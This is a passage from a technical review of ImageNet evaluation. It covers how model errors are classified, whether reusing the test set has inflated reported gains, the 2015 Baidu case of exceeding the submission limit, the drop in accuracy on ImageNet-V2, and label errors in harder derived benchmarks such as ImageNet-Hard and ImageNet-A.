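Most older networks, including AlexNet, got between 10 and 25 photographs right. AlexNet can beat ViT-3B here because the photographs were chosen from those ViT-3B had missed. The fairest scores come from recent models that played no part in the selection, and the best of these, the fine-tuned version of CoCa, got 42 right. With so few photographs, its true accuracy could be from about 50% to 73%. Vasudevan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look at the individual mistakes instead of ranking models by this score.

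### Sorting the mistakes of 962 models

A panel can't review hundreds of models. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2023), Peychev, Müller and colleagues replaced it with a program that tries a series of explanations for each error, starting with the least serious:

1. The answer means the same as the label or includes it, as "tusker" includes "African elephant".
2. The answer names another object that reviewers found in the photograph.
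3. The answer and a correct class belong to the same group of similar classes. The researchers defined 161 such groups by hand.
4. The object has no class of its own, and the answer is a similar class. To test this, the program finds the ten most similar training photographs and uses CLIP to compare the picture with names from outside the 1,000 classes.
5. The photograph is on Vasudevan and colleagues' list of unusual examples.
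6. The answer often appears in photographs together with a correct class, as skis do with ski masks.

The first two explanations mean that the model made no mistake. The program counts an error as a severe failure if it fits none of the six explanations.

Up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors were valid answers missing from the original labels. As models became more accurate, the number of these false errors first rose and then fell. The rise makes sense because better models recognise more of the objects in a picture. Peychev and colleagues attribute the fall to models learning which of several valid classes ImageNet tends to use as the label.

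Severe failures declined faster than top-1 errors. For objects, the decline became about three times as steep once models passed roughly 80% top-1 accuracy. Models pretrained on more images also had a smaller share of severe failures than other models with the same multi-label accuracy. Peychev and colleagues conclude that top-1 accuracy understates how good models are but is still useful because it predicts the types of errors they make.

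The program classifies some types of error less reliably than others. It left 62 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes unexplained, though the panel had assigned a type to every one. For the rest, its classification matched the panel's 73% of the time, mainly because confusions between similar classes are common and easy to detect. It recognised 192 of the 242 confusions of this kind that the panel identified, but only 7 of the 52 errors that the panel blamed on misleading surroundings. A "severe failure" is any mistake the program could not explain, which is not the same as a "major" mistake. The trend across 962 models is therefore good evidence that errors become easier to explain as accuracy rises, but weaker evidence that they become less obvious to people.

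### The errors of a newer model

ReImageNet can be used to check EVA-02, a more recent model, without a key built from earlier models' answers. Its annotators looked at every photograph, including those where the model matches the original label. On the 43,964 photographs whose label is right, EVA-02 gave 1,393 answers (3.2%) that the annotators did not accept. Some of these answers may name objects that the annotators overlooked, but a better model could probably still improve on well over a thousand photographs without learning any label errors.

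EVA-02 made another 2,754 errors on the 4,150 photographs where the label is wrong but some other class is valid. These photographs make up less than a tenth of the test but two thirds of EVA-02's errors. Other models have difficulty with them too. Of the photographs that all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers in Guo's study got wrong, 61% had a wrong label.

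## Has repeated use of the same validation images inflated reported gains?

Repeated use has probably inflated reported gains only a little. When researchers built a new test set by the original method, models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it, but they stayed in almost the same order, and the newest models lost no more than older ones. Most of the drop came from how the researchers had selected the new photographs. Scores can also be too high because models learn patterns specific to ImageNet's labelling or because their pretraining data includes validation photographs, and both effects are harder to measure.

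### Picking the best of many models

A model's score on 50,000 photographs depends partly on luck, because it would get slightly more or fewer right on another 50,000 of the same kind. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the score typically differs from that figure by about 0.18 points. If a team trained 1,000 models with this true accuracy and unrelated errors, then kept the one with the highest score, that score would be about 80.6% on average. On new photographs, the chosen model would average 80%.

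Statisticians can put a limit on this effect. Write *R<sub>S</sub>*(*f*) for the error rate of model *f* on the *n* test photographs and *R<sub>D</sub>*(*f*) for its error rate on all photographs of the same kind. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the two differ by more than *ε*. The union bound then adds up these chances for *k* models. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the result:

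$$\Pr\left[\,|R_S(f_t)-R_D(f_t)|>\varepsilon\ \text{for some}\ t\le k\,\right]\le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right side to 5% and *n* to 50,000 gives a margin that covers all *k* scores at once with 95% probability:

| Number of models, fixed in advance | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 points |
| 100 | 0.91 points |
| 10,000 | 1.14 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1.32 points |

The margin grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models, so testing even a million models does little harm. The formula is also conservative because it covers models of any accuracy. It allows only 550 models if every score must be within one percentage point of its true value. Using an exact calculation for models with 75.6% accuracy, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) raised that limit to 257,397 models in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*.

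### Using earlier scores to design the next model

These bounds hold only if someone chooses all the models before seeing any scores. But researchers usually look at one model's score, change something and test again, so each new model depends on the validation images through the earlier scores.

Blum and Hardt show how much worse this can be with an attack on a contest that has two classes and hidden labels:

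1. Submit *k* lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each test item, give the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance on these items, and the vote combines those small advantages. With *k* lists and *n* labels, the vote's gain over chance grows with √(*k*/*n*), while the gain from picking the best single list grows with √(log *k*/*n*). With 50,000 labels, the best of 1,000 random lists would score about 50.7%, and the vote would score about 53%. With 10,000 lists, the figures would be 50.9% and 60%. On new items, the vote would still be right half the time.

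Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) found in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that ImageNet's thousand classes make such an attack harder. Their analysis assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the right answers. But a good classifier often narrows a photograph down to two or three classes, so the real protection is probably smaller.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a way for contest organisers to prevent this kind of overfitting. The server computes each submission's error rate as usual. If it is lower than the team's previous best by more than a set margin, the server publishes the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it just repeats the previous best. In the attack above, almost no random list beats the best so far by enough, so the attacker learns almost nothing from submitting more of them. Blum and Hardt proved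 that the error in the published best score is at most on the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

however the team chooses its submissions. Here too, *k* appears only inside a logarithm.

They also designed a version that sets its own margin by requiring an improvement larger than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. In a simulated attack with 4,000 labels, its published scores stayed within the range that chance would explain, while those of an ordinary leaderboard, which published every score to five decimal places, became strongly biased. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a machine-learning contest on the website Kaggle, the two methods gave nearly the same ranking because the contestants had hardly overfitted.

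Blum and Hardt suggest an explanation for this. If people use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore smaller differences, they are in effect following the Ladder. With ImageNet's validation set, this depends entirely on self-restraint, because anyone can see a model's exact score and which images it got wrong.

### The Baidu case

ImageNet's organisers relied on a limit of two submissions a week for the hidden test set, which works only if each team has one account. The Ladder has the same weakness, because the number of test items it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

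In May 2015, ImageNet announced that a group had used multiple accounts to get around the submission limit. Two weeks later, it identified the group as a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company. ImageNet found that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The rules would have allowed just under 50 over the whole period.

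Baidu's team had reported a record top-5 error of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%, according to The Register (2015). The organisers said that these results might not be comparable with those of other teams and asked the team not to submit anything for 12 months. Baidu scientist Ren Wu signed an apology on the team's behalf. Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Baidu then dismissed a team leader who, it said, had directed junior engineers to exceed the submission limit. AIwire (2015) identified the dismissed scientist as Wu, who denied breaking any rules and called the allegation of cheating "completely baseless".

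The organisers gave two reasons why extra submissions matter. First, a team can pick whichever of many similar models happens to score best. If all 200 submissions had been equally good and their errors unrelated, picking the best would have lowered the error rate by about 0.18 points, nearly the whole lead over Google. But the permitted number of submissions would have lowered it by about 0.15 points, so the extra ones added only about 0.03. Second, a team can use test scores to decide which methods to develop next, and no simple formula gives an upper limit on that benefit.

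The validation set has never had a submission limit, and researchers routinely use it in both of these ways. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) points out that PyTorch's official training example measures validation accuracy after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. The published code for DeiT, BEiT and MAE, three well-known vision transformer methods, labels the validation set "test".

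### A new test set

To find out whether all this had inflated scores, Recht and colleagues needed photographs on which nobody had tuned a model. They built ImageNet-V2 as follows:

1. They collected candidates from Flickr, the main source of the validation set, and kept only photographs that people had uploaded at around the same time as the originals.
2. At least ten crowd workers judged each candidate, in grids that also contained original validation photographs. The share of workers who selected a photograph as showing its class is its selection frequency.
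3. For each class, they picked ten candidates with the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals. If 40% of the original goldfish photographs had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, for instance, so would four of the ten new ones.
4. They reviewed the chosen photographs by hand and removed the ones that were wrong.

They then ran 66 existing models on the resulting 10,000 photographs. These are some of the results:

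| Model | Validation set | ImageNet-V2 | Drop | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. If *A*<sub>old</sub> and *A*<sub>new</sub> are a model's scores on the two test sets, and *A* and *A′* are its accuracies on all the photographs that the old and new procedures could have produced, then

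$$A_{\text{old}}-A_{\text{new}}=\underbrace{(A_{\text{old}}-A)}_{\text{reuse}}+\underbrace{(A-A')}_{\text{different photographs}}+\underbrace{(A'-A_{\text{new}})}_{\text{chance}}$$

With 10,000 photographs, chance explains about one point at most. The other two parts cannot be separated for a single model, but comparing many models can help. Later models could benefit more from reuse because their designers built on years of earlier validation scores. If reuse had inflated their scores, they should lose more accuracy on new photographs than older models do.

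The opposite happened. The scores fit a straight line closely:

$$\text{accuracy on ImageNet-V2}=1.11\times\text{validation accuracy}-20.2$$

Each extra point of accuracy on the validation set went with an average of 1.11 extra points on the new photographs (95% interval 1.07 to 1.19). If models had heavily overfitted the validation set, gains on the new photographs would have shrunk among the highest-scoring models. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse of the validation set was an unlikely cause of the drop in accuracy, and that the new photographs were probably slightly harder.

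They acknowledged that this test can't detect overfitting from reuse if it raised every model's score by the same amount, because the slope would not change.

A slope above one is also less impressive than it sounds, because a harder test can produce it by itself. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each photograph has a difficulty *τ* and each classifier a skill *s*. The chance of a right answer is Φ(*s* − *τ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², then

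$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

If the new photographs are simply harder on average, every classifier moves down by the same distance on the scale Φ<sup>−1</sup>(accuracy). The same shift lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points at 80% than at 60%, so this shift alone would make better models lose less.

On this scale, the scores in the table fall by 0.31 for AlexNet, 0.35 for VGG-19, 0.34 for ResNet-152, 0.35 for NASNet-A and 0.36 for PNASNet. The drops are nearly equal from VGG-19 onwards, so there is little sign that newer models had adapted more to the validation photographs. If reuse had inflated PNASNet's validation score by one point, its drop would be about 0.04 larger. Chance alone can shift each drop by 0.03, so this check could reveal several points of extra inflation in the newer models, but not half a point.

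### Where the drop came from

The size of the drop was still a puzzle, since the new photographs were supposed to match the originals. Recht and colleagues had a clue. They had also built two easier test sets from the same candidates, and the average change in accuracy depended heavily on the selection frequency:

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
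|---|---|---|
| Matched to the originals | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| All at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original photographs had an average frequency of 0.71, so the matched set should, if anything, have been slightly easier. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching was inaccurate because the frequencies were only estimates.

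Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would select a photograph. ImageNet's creators had already screened the originals but not the Flickr candidates, which were worse on average. A candidate selected by eight out of ten workers was therefore quite likely to be a mediocre photograph that had scored well by chance, while an original with the same score was more likely to be good. As a result, matching the two groups by measured selection frequency paired good originals with weaker candidates.

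Engstrom and colleagues compare this to having a pile of coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one in a thousand of the fair coins will land heads every time, and only more flips would distinguish those from the rigged coins.

They also worked out the effect for a simplified case in which the true frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the candidates' frequencies *s* follow a beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β*, and the originals' follow one with *α* + 1 and *β*, then matching with *n* workers gives a mixture:

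$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{original}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

In their example, with ten workers and *α* = *β* = 2, 71% of the new test set would have the intended frequencies and 29% would be no better than the unfiltered candidates.

To measure the actual effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed old and new photographs together, each to 40 workers. The workers selected the originals 85.2% of the time and the ImageNet-V2 photographs 80.7% of the time. Both figures are higher than before, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and admitted only workers with a good record. These changes applied equally to both sets, so they don't explain why workers now selected the originals more often. The original data support the same conclusion, since the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching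 with five of the workers' answers per photograph instead of ten.

They then estimated what models would score on ImageNet-V2 if its photographs had the same true selection frequencies as the originals:

| Method | Remaining drop |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Give photographs more or less weight, using the 40 workers' answers | 5.7 points |
| Also extrapolate to an unlimited number of workers | 4.6 points |
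| Fit smooth curves to the true frequencies | 3.6 points (± 1.5) |

By the last method, the faulty matching accounts for about 70% of the drop. The corrected slope is 1.01 ± 0.09, so later models no longer gain more on the new photographs than on the old ones. But ten points of progress on the validation set still went with about ten points on new photographs, or between nine and eleven given the margin of error.

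Engstrom and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining 3.6 points comes from reuse, and they give two other possible causes. The correction does not account for some workers selecting more photographs than others regardless of what they see. Standards may also have changed between the two projects, and only the original photographs had to satisfy workers around 2010 as well as those in the later comparison. Inflation from reuse was therefore probably below 3.6 points on average, and may have been close to zero.

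The five trained people Shankar and colleagues tested in 2020 were only about one percentage point less accurate on ImageNet-V2 than on the original validation images, so the ImageNet-V2 photographs can't be much harder for someone who looks carefully. This doesn't contradict the correction, because a hurried crowd worker and a model can both miss a small or partly hidden object that a trained person still recognises.

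All of these results come from models published by early 2019, and researchers have reused the validation set for years since then. In 2026, Guo ran 36 models on ImageNet-V2, and they averaged 72%. The models that Guo had set aside for testing averaged 79% on the validation set. This gap of about seven points is smaller than the 11.5 points that Recht and colleagues' 2019 line predicts for a model at 79%. If reuse had become a serious problem since 2019, the gap should have widened. The comparison is rough because it uses rounded averages. Many newer models were also trained on much larger image collections, which may help them with difficult photographs.

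### Why reuse has done so little harm

A cleaner test would use new photographs from exactly the same source, so that any drop in accuracy beyond chance must come from reuse. ImageNet's creators kept no such reserve with public results, but Kaggle does something similar by randomly splitting each contest's test set into a public part, which determines the scores contestants see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner.

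Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average difference was within two points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Five contests had larger differences, but their test sets were very small, came from only a few people, or were not split randomly.

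Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the best public scores. In the four most popular Kaggle contests scored by accuracy, which had up to 35,247 submissions each, the public and private scores of the top tenth differed by about one point at most, and in one contest the private scores were higher. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that a test set of at least 10,000 examples is reasonably safe from overfitting, and ImageNet's validation set is five times that size. But Kaggle contestants never see the test labels and have limited time, while ImageNet's validation labels have been public for over a decade.

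Mania and colleagues argue that reuse does less harm than the theory allows partly because the models are very similar. They found that two of the 66 models from the ImageNet-V2 study were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of the photographs, compared with 62% if their errors had been unrelated. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the photographs, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

If models make nearly the same errors, luck in the choice of test images raises or lowers their scores together, so picking the highest score exploits only the luck that differs between models. Among 1,000 models with a true accuracy of 75.6%, the highest score would be expected to exceed that figure by about 0.6 points if their errors were unrelated, but by only about 0.4 points if they agreed as often as these 66 models do. Mania and colleagues calculate that this similarity roughly quadruples the number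 of models that people can safely test, to about a million. They proved this for models fixed in advance. They also found that networks that an automatic search had designed step by step from earlier scores agreed on about 97.5% of another dataset's test images.

Fregonara and colleagues measured the inflation directly by deliberately tuning models on the test set. They used five smaller datasets because they had to train 36,000 models. The closest to ImageNet was CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. For each of eight networks, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the best one first by its score on a separate validation set and then by its score on the test set. They repeated this 30 times with different splits of the data.

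Choosing by the test score raised CIFAR-10 test accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, about half the normal variation between runs, and didn't change the order of the eight networks. Across all five datasets, tuning every model on the test set changed the order of only two pairs of models, both too close to separate. Tuning only one model on the test set changed the order much more, and 18 of the 40 models could overtake a rival this way.

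This suggests that rankings on ImageNet are fairly safe as long as every team tunes on the validation set, but that a team that avoids doing so is at a disadvantage. The experiment can't settle how large the effect is on ImageNet itself, because trying thirty random settings is a much weaker form of reuse than a decade of researchers building on each other's best designs. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a broader study of automatic tuning, found that in about 60% of searches, tuning longer on the validation data had not led to a worse final choice.

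### Learning ImageNet's labelling habits

A model can also score too high without reuse of the validation images, because it can learn labelling errors and habits that the training and validation sets share.

ImageNet-V2 is a poor test for this because it imitates the labelling process that created the habits. Its labels also come from search queries, and its workers also judged one class at a time. A model that has learned to answer "pickelhaube" for a soldier in a spiked helmet gets credit on both test sets. The preserved ranking and the slope of about one therefore show that progress carries over to new photographs with ImageNet-style labels, but not that models have improved equally at recognising what is in a picture.

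Scores on independently made labels are more informative. EVA-02 leads the giant SigLIP 2, a zero-shot model, by 4.6 points on the original labels but by only 2.4 on those of Volkov and colleagues. Part of this 2.2-point drop comes from more lenient scoring, so it is not a pure measure of learned labelling habits. It is still far larger than the 0.08 to 0.18 points gained on CIFAR-10 by deliberately tuning on the test set.

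### Validation photographs in the pretraining data

Most of the validation photographs came from a public website, and many current models learn from images collected from the web. Some of these collections probably contain validation photographs or near-copies, such as resized versions. A model could then do well on those photographs because it saw them in training.

If a share *d* of the validation photographs had copies in the pretraining data, and a model's accuracy on them would otherwise be *a*, the copies could raise its overall score by at most *d*(1 − *a*). With 2% of the photographs copied and an accuracy of 85%, the gain could be up to 0.3 percentage points. That would hardly matter when comparing AlexNet with a modern network, but it is more than the 0.22-point gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores on record.

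The real gain would usually be smaller, because a web caption may say where someone took a photograph rather than what it shows. A copy can even lower the score if the model learns something from it that contradicts ImageNet's label, as the 797 exact copies in ImageNet's own training set probably do.

Outsiders can't count the copies of ImageNet's validation images in private collections such as Google's JFT, on which several of the record models were trained. Teams can search public collections automatically. *FineVision* (2025) introduces a large open collection for training models on images and text, and describes a search of it for images from 66 public benchmarks. A network designed to detect copies converted every image into a list of numbers, and the team flagged training images whose numbers were very close to those of a test image. The team left the flagged images in the released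 collection because a close match doesn't prove that an image is a copy. The 66 benchmarks are for models that answer questions about pictures, so the results don't show how common ImageNet's validation images are in such data.

Training images can also resemble the validation images without being copies. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested how much this matters. The researchers removed duplicates from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, leaving about 200 million. They then trained CLIP models on versions of this set that also excluded the images most similar to ImageNet's validation images. This lowered accuracy more than removing random or dissimilar images did, but they concluded that similarity was not enough to explain CLIP's performance.

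The loss of accuracy in that experiment is not evidence of inflated scores. Training on many pictures of whippets that resemble those in the validation set makes a model better at recognising whippets. Only copies of validation images give it an advantage that disappears on new photographs. Even testing on ImageNet-V2 may no longer reveal that advantage, because its photographs come from the same website and have been public since 2019, so newer models may have seen them too.

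## Do the harder tests derived from ImageNet avoid its errors?

The harder tests mostly do not avoid label errors. Tests with new pictures avoid ImageNet's mislabelled photographs but have label errors of their own. The risk is greatest in tests made only of pictures that models get wrong, because these can include mislabelled pictures that models identified correctly. In ImageNet-Hard, one such test, about a third of the photographs from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A, another, has a label error rate of about 10%, similar to ImageNet's own.

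### Six harder tests

- ImageNet-Sketch has 50 black-and-white drawings for each of the 1,000 classes. The team behind *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) found them by searching Google for "sketch of" and the class name, then removed bad results by hand.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 classes. It comes from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020).
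- ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs that paid workers took in their own homes, with instructions on which object to use and how to pose it. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, included 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 web photographs from 200 classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept only photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong.
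- ImageNet-D has 4,835 artificial images from 113 classes. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, generated them from prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field" and kept those that four models got wrong.
- ImageNet-Hard has 10,980 images from ImageNet and several of its derived tests. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, kept images that a CLIP model got wrong however they cropped them.

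The first five tests use ImageNet's classes but have new images and labels, so ImageNet's individual label errors do not carry over, though problems with its class list can. ImageNet-Hard also reuses images, and more than half of its images are ImageNet validation photographs. Some of these have artificial snow, fog or noise added, as in ImageNet-C, an older test made entirely of altered validation photographs. These alterations do not correct wrong labels.

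### Why a filter for hard photographs collects wrong labels

Suppose the builders of a test start with *N* photographs and keep only those that certain models get wrong. Let *π* be the share of all photographs with a wrong label, *f* the share of all photographs that survive the filter, and *c* the share of mislabelled photographs that survive. The filter then keeps *Nf* photographs, of which *Nπc* are mislabelled. The share of survivors with a wrong label is

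$$\theta=\frac{N\pi c}{Nf}=\frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Guo uses this relation in *Hard or Mislabeled?*. It holds for any filter, and it means the error rate rises whenever the filter keeps a larger share of the mislabelled photographs than of all photographs.

Guo tested such filters on ImageNet's validation set, where ReImageNet shows which labels are wrong. The study used 103 classifiers: 67 trained on ImageNet's labels, 22 zero-shot models, and 14 pretrained on very large collections before training on ImageNet. Excluding photographs that ReImageNet's annotators were unsure about, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. The table compares a filter that uses one ResNet-50 with one that requires 66 of the ImageNet-trained classifiers to fail. The survival rates for each type of label are calculated from Guo's counts.

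| | ResNet-50 is wrong | All 66 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving photographs | 11,518 | 1,833 |
| Share of all photographs that survive (*f*) | 23.5% | 3.75% |
| Share of mislabelled photographs that survive (*c*) | 59% | 21% |
| Share of correctly labelled photographs that survive | 19% | 1.6% |
| Share of survivors with a wrong label (*θ*) | 28% | 61% |

For the single network, the relation gives a mislabelled share of 0.111 × 0.59 / 0.235, or 28%. The stricter filter removes most mislabelled photographs, because at least one of the 66 classifiers often repeats the wrong label, but it removes a much larger share of the correctly labelled ones. A mislabelled photograph is about three times as likely as a correctly labelled one to survive the single-network filter, and more than 12 times as likely to survive the 66-classifier filter.

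There are 1,892 photographs that all 66 classifiers got wrong, including 59 on which the annotators were unsure. Of the 1,892, 61% have a wrong label. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a model may have named a different one. Only 11% are correctly labelled photographs of a single object, the kind a hard test should contain.

Guo also ranked photographs by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the label, which is close to how researchers search for label errors. Guo then took as many of the lowest-ranked photographs as the strict filter had selected. Of these, 58% had a wrong label, and 77% had also been selected by the filter. A strict filter for hard photographs therefore selects mostly the same photographs as a search for label errors, but the builders of harder tests keep those photographs in the test.

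### Predicting the error rate of a filter

Guo tried 462 filters that differed in how many of the 66 models had to fail and on how many random crops of each photograph. The results lay close to a single curve:

$$c\approx 1.30\,f^{0.53},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta\approx 1.30\,\pi f^{-0.47}$$

Halving the share of survivors therefore raises their error rate by a factor of about 1.4. Guo fitted slightly different constants for different types of filter and used them to predict results for models left out of the fit. The predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, both for the zero-shot models and for those with large-scale pretraining. However, the new models were tested on the same photographs, and predicting their results is easier than predicting results on new photographs.

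The predictions for other cases were less consistent. For the first three rows below, Guo applied the rules of published tests to ImageNet's own validation photographs:

| Filter | Predicted share of wrong labels | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| All 66 classifiers wrong, on ImageNet-V2 | 45.7% | 66.7% |

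The ImageNet-V2 result uses a separate human relabelling from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku and colleagues, 2024). On ImageNet-V2, the curve was accurate for photographs that one ResNet-50 got wrong, but it became too low as the selection required more models to get the same photograph wrong.

It was also too low on CIFAR-10, where only 0.8% of labels disagree with most people's answers. One of the strictest filters left 13 images, seven of which had a wrong label. Individual CIFAR-10 models miss about the same share of mislabelled images as ImageNet models do, but far fewer correctly labelled ones. In the relation above, *c* is similar and *f* is much smaller, so *θ* is higher.

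Hard tests are more difficult to build with today's models, because a more accurate model appears to get fewer photographs wrong, and a larger share of those are mislabelled. Among the 66 ImageNet classifiers, the share of a model's apparent mistakes that fall on wrong labels rises from 18% for AlexNet to 42% for the most accurate model.

### Errors in ImageNet-Hard

Taesiri and colleagues resized each image to 36 scales and took nine crops at each, 324 in total. They kept the image only if CLIP was wrong on every crop. They did this to exclude photographs that a model gets wrong merely because the object is too small or off-centre.

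Cropping can also lead a model to the original label of a mislabelled photograph, perhaps because a crop can single out an object that resembles the labelled one. Guo checked this on the photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong at first. At least one crop produced the original label for 90% of the correctly labelled photographs and 78% of the mislabelled ones. Mislabelled photographs were therefore still about twice as likely to have no crop that produced the original label.

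Taesiri and colleagues knew that some labels could be wrong. They started with 13,925 surviving images and removed 295 that were clearly unusable, such as a black picture labelled "great white shark". One author then flagged 3,133 doubtful labels for students to review, and the team removed 2,280 images after the review. They removed another 370 because they belonged to overlapping classes such as "tub" and "bathtub". The team estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

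Guo matched 5,646 of the remaining images to their originals in ImageNet's validation set. ReImageNet had a definite answer for 5,464, and for 32% of those, none of the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts was correct. That is below the 53.6% from the filter alone, probably in large part because of the manual cleaning, but nearly three times ImageNet's own error rate. ImageNet-Hard also accepts ReaL's labels, but for 93% of the matched images the original label is the only accepted answer.

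The evidence on images from other sources is weaker. One volunteer checked 200 of them without seeing any model's answers, and judged 41% of the 143 clear cases to be mislabelled. The rate was 34% for sketches and 66% for ObjectNet photographs. The ObjectNet rate comes from only 32 photographs, and some of the labels judged wrong may be correct, since the workers who took the photographs knew what the objects were even if nobody else can tell.

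### Why ImageNet-A has fewer errors

The same volunteer checked 200 images from ImageNet-A and judged 14 of the 140 clear cases, or 10%, to be mislabelled. The uncertainty range is 5% to 16%, so the rate could match ImageNet's 11.1% or the 6.5% that Guo found for the same 200 classes in ImageNet. It could also be higher, because the volunteer could not decide on the other 60 images and missed four of 14 known errors in a separate check.

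One reason for the low rate is the choice of classes. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted every mistake to be glaring, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle, so they left out classes that are hard to tell apart and classes that tend to overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee". This prevented many likely label errors before they collected any photographs.

They also selected the final photographs by hand. For the class "dragonfly", they downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, and the ResNet-50 filter left 8,925. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear, which left 1,452, and chose 80 clear photographs from those. Graduate students memorised the classes so they could reject photographs showing more than one. The team estimated that people classify about 90% of the finished test correctly.

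The filter alone would not have kept the error rate down. When Guo applied its rule to ImageNet's photographs of the 200 classes, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. The curve predicts 60.4%, and the result was far lower because the models could choose only among those 200 classes. With all 1,000 classes available, 6.9% of the photographs survived, and 28% of those had a wrong label. With 200 classes, only 2.3% survived, but the error rate was about the same. Limiting the answers prevents confusions with the other 800 classes, and these confusions seem to be about as common on correctly labelled photographs as on mislabelled ones. Fewer photographs therefore survive without the filter becoming better at selecting errors, so a curve based on the number of survivors overestimates the error rate.

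ImageNet-A is difficult partly because of how its photographs are framed. Taesiri and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on it from 0.09% to 14.58% just by enlarging the photographs and cropping to the centre, which suggests that many of the objects are small and central.

ImageNet-D's labels come from the prompts, so a label is wrong when the image generator fails to draw the requested object. One of the four models used to filter the images, a CLIP model, recognised the object in 95.8% of the unfiltered images with varied backgrounds. The filter removed those images, so at most 4.2% could remain. If the generator had drawn the wrong object in just 1% of cases, and the models had rejected the label every time, at least 24% of the remaining images would have been mislabelled. Zhang and colleagues therefore had people check the remaining images. The 679 crowd workers agreed with one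 another 91% of the time, but they could also accept an object that only served the same purpose as the labelled one. Guo tested ImageNet-D's filter but did not check its labels.

### Estimating errors from two models' agreement

Relabelling every derived test by hand would take a great deal of work. Volkov and colleagues instead estimated the number of errors from photographs on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and the giant SigLIP 2, give the same answer:

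1. On ImageNet's validation set, they measured how often a shared answer is wrong according to ReImageNet. Call this rate *ε*<sub>0</sub>.
2. On the derived test, they measured how often a shared answer differs from the test's label. Call this rate *ε*<sub>1</sub>.
3. They attributed the difference to wrong labels. If the models agree on *n* images of the derived test, the estimated number of errors is (*ε*<sub>1</sub> − *ε*<sub>0</sub>) × *n*.

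For ImageNet-V2, this gives (11.15% − 4.74%) × 6,801, or 436 wrong labels. The value of *ε*<sub>0</sub> varies between tests because Volkov and colleagues calculated it only for the classes in each test. Their results also include CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs:

| Test | *ε*<sub>0</sub> | *ε*<sub>1</sub> | Estimated wrong labels | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 | 5.8% |
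| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
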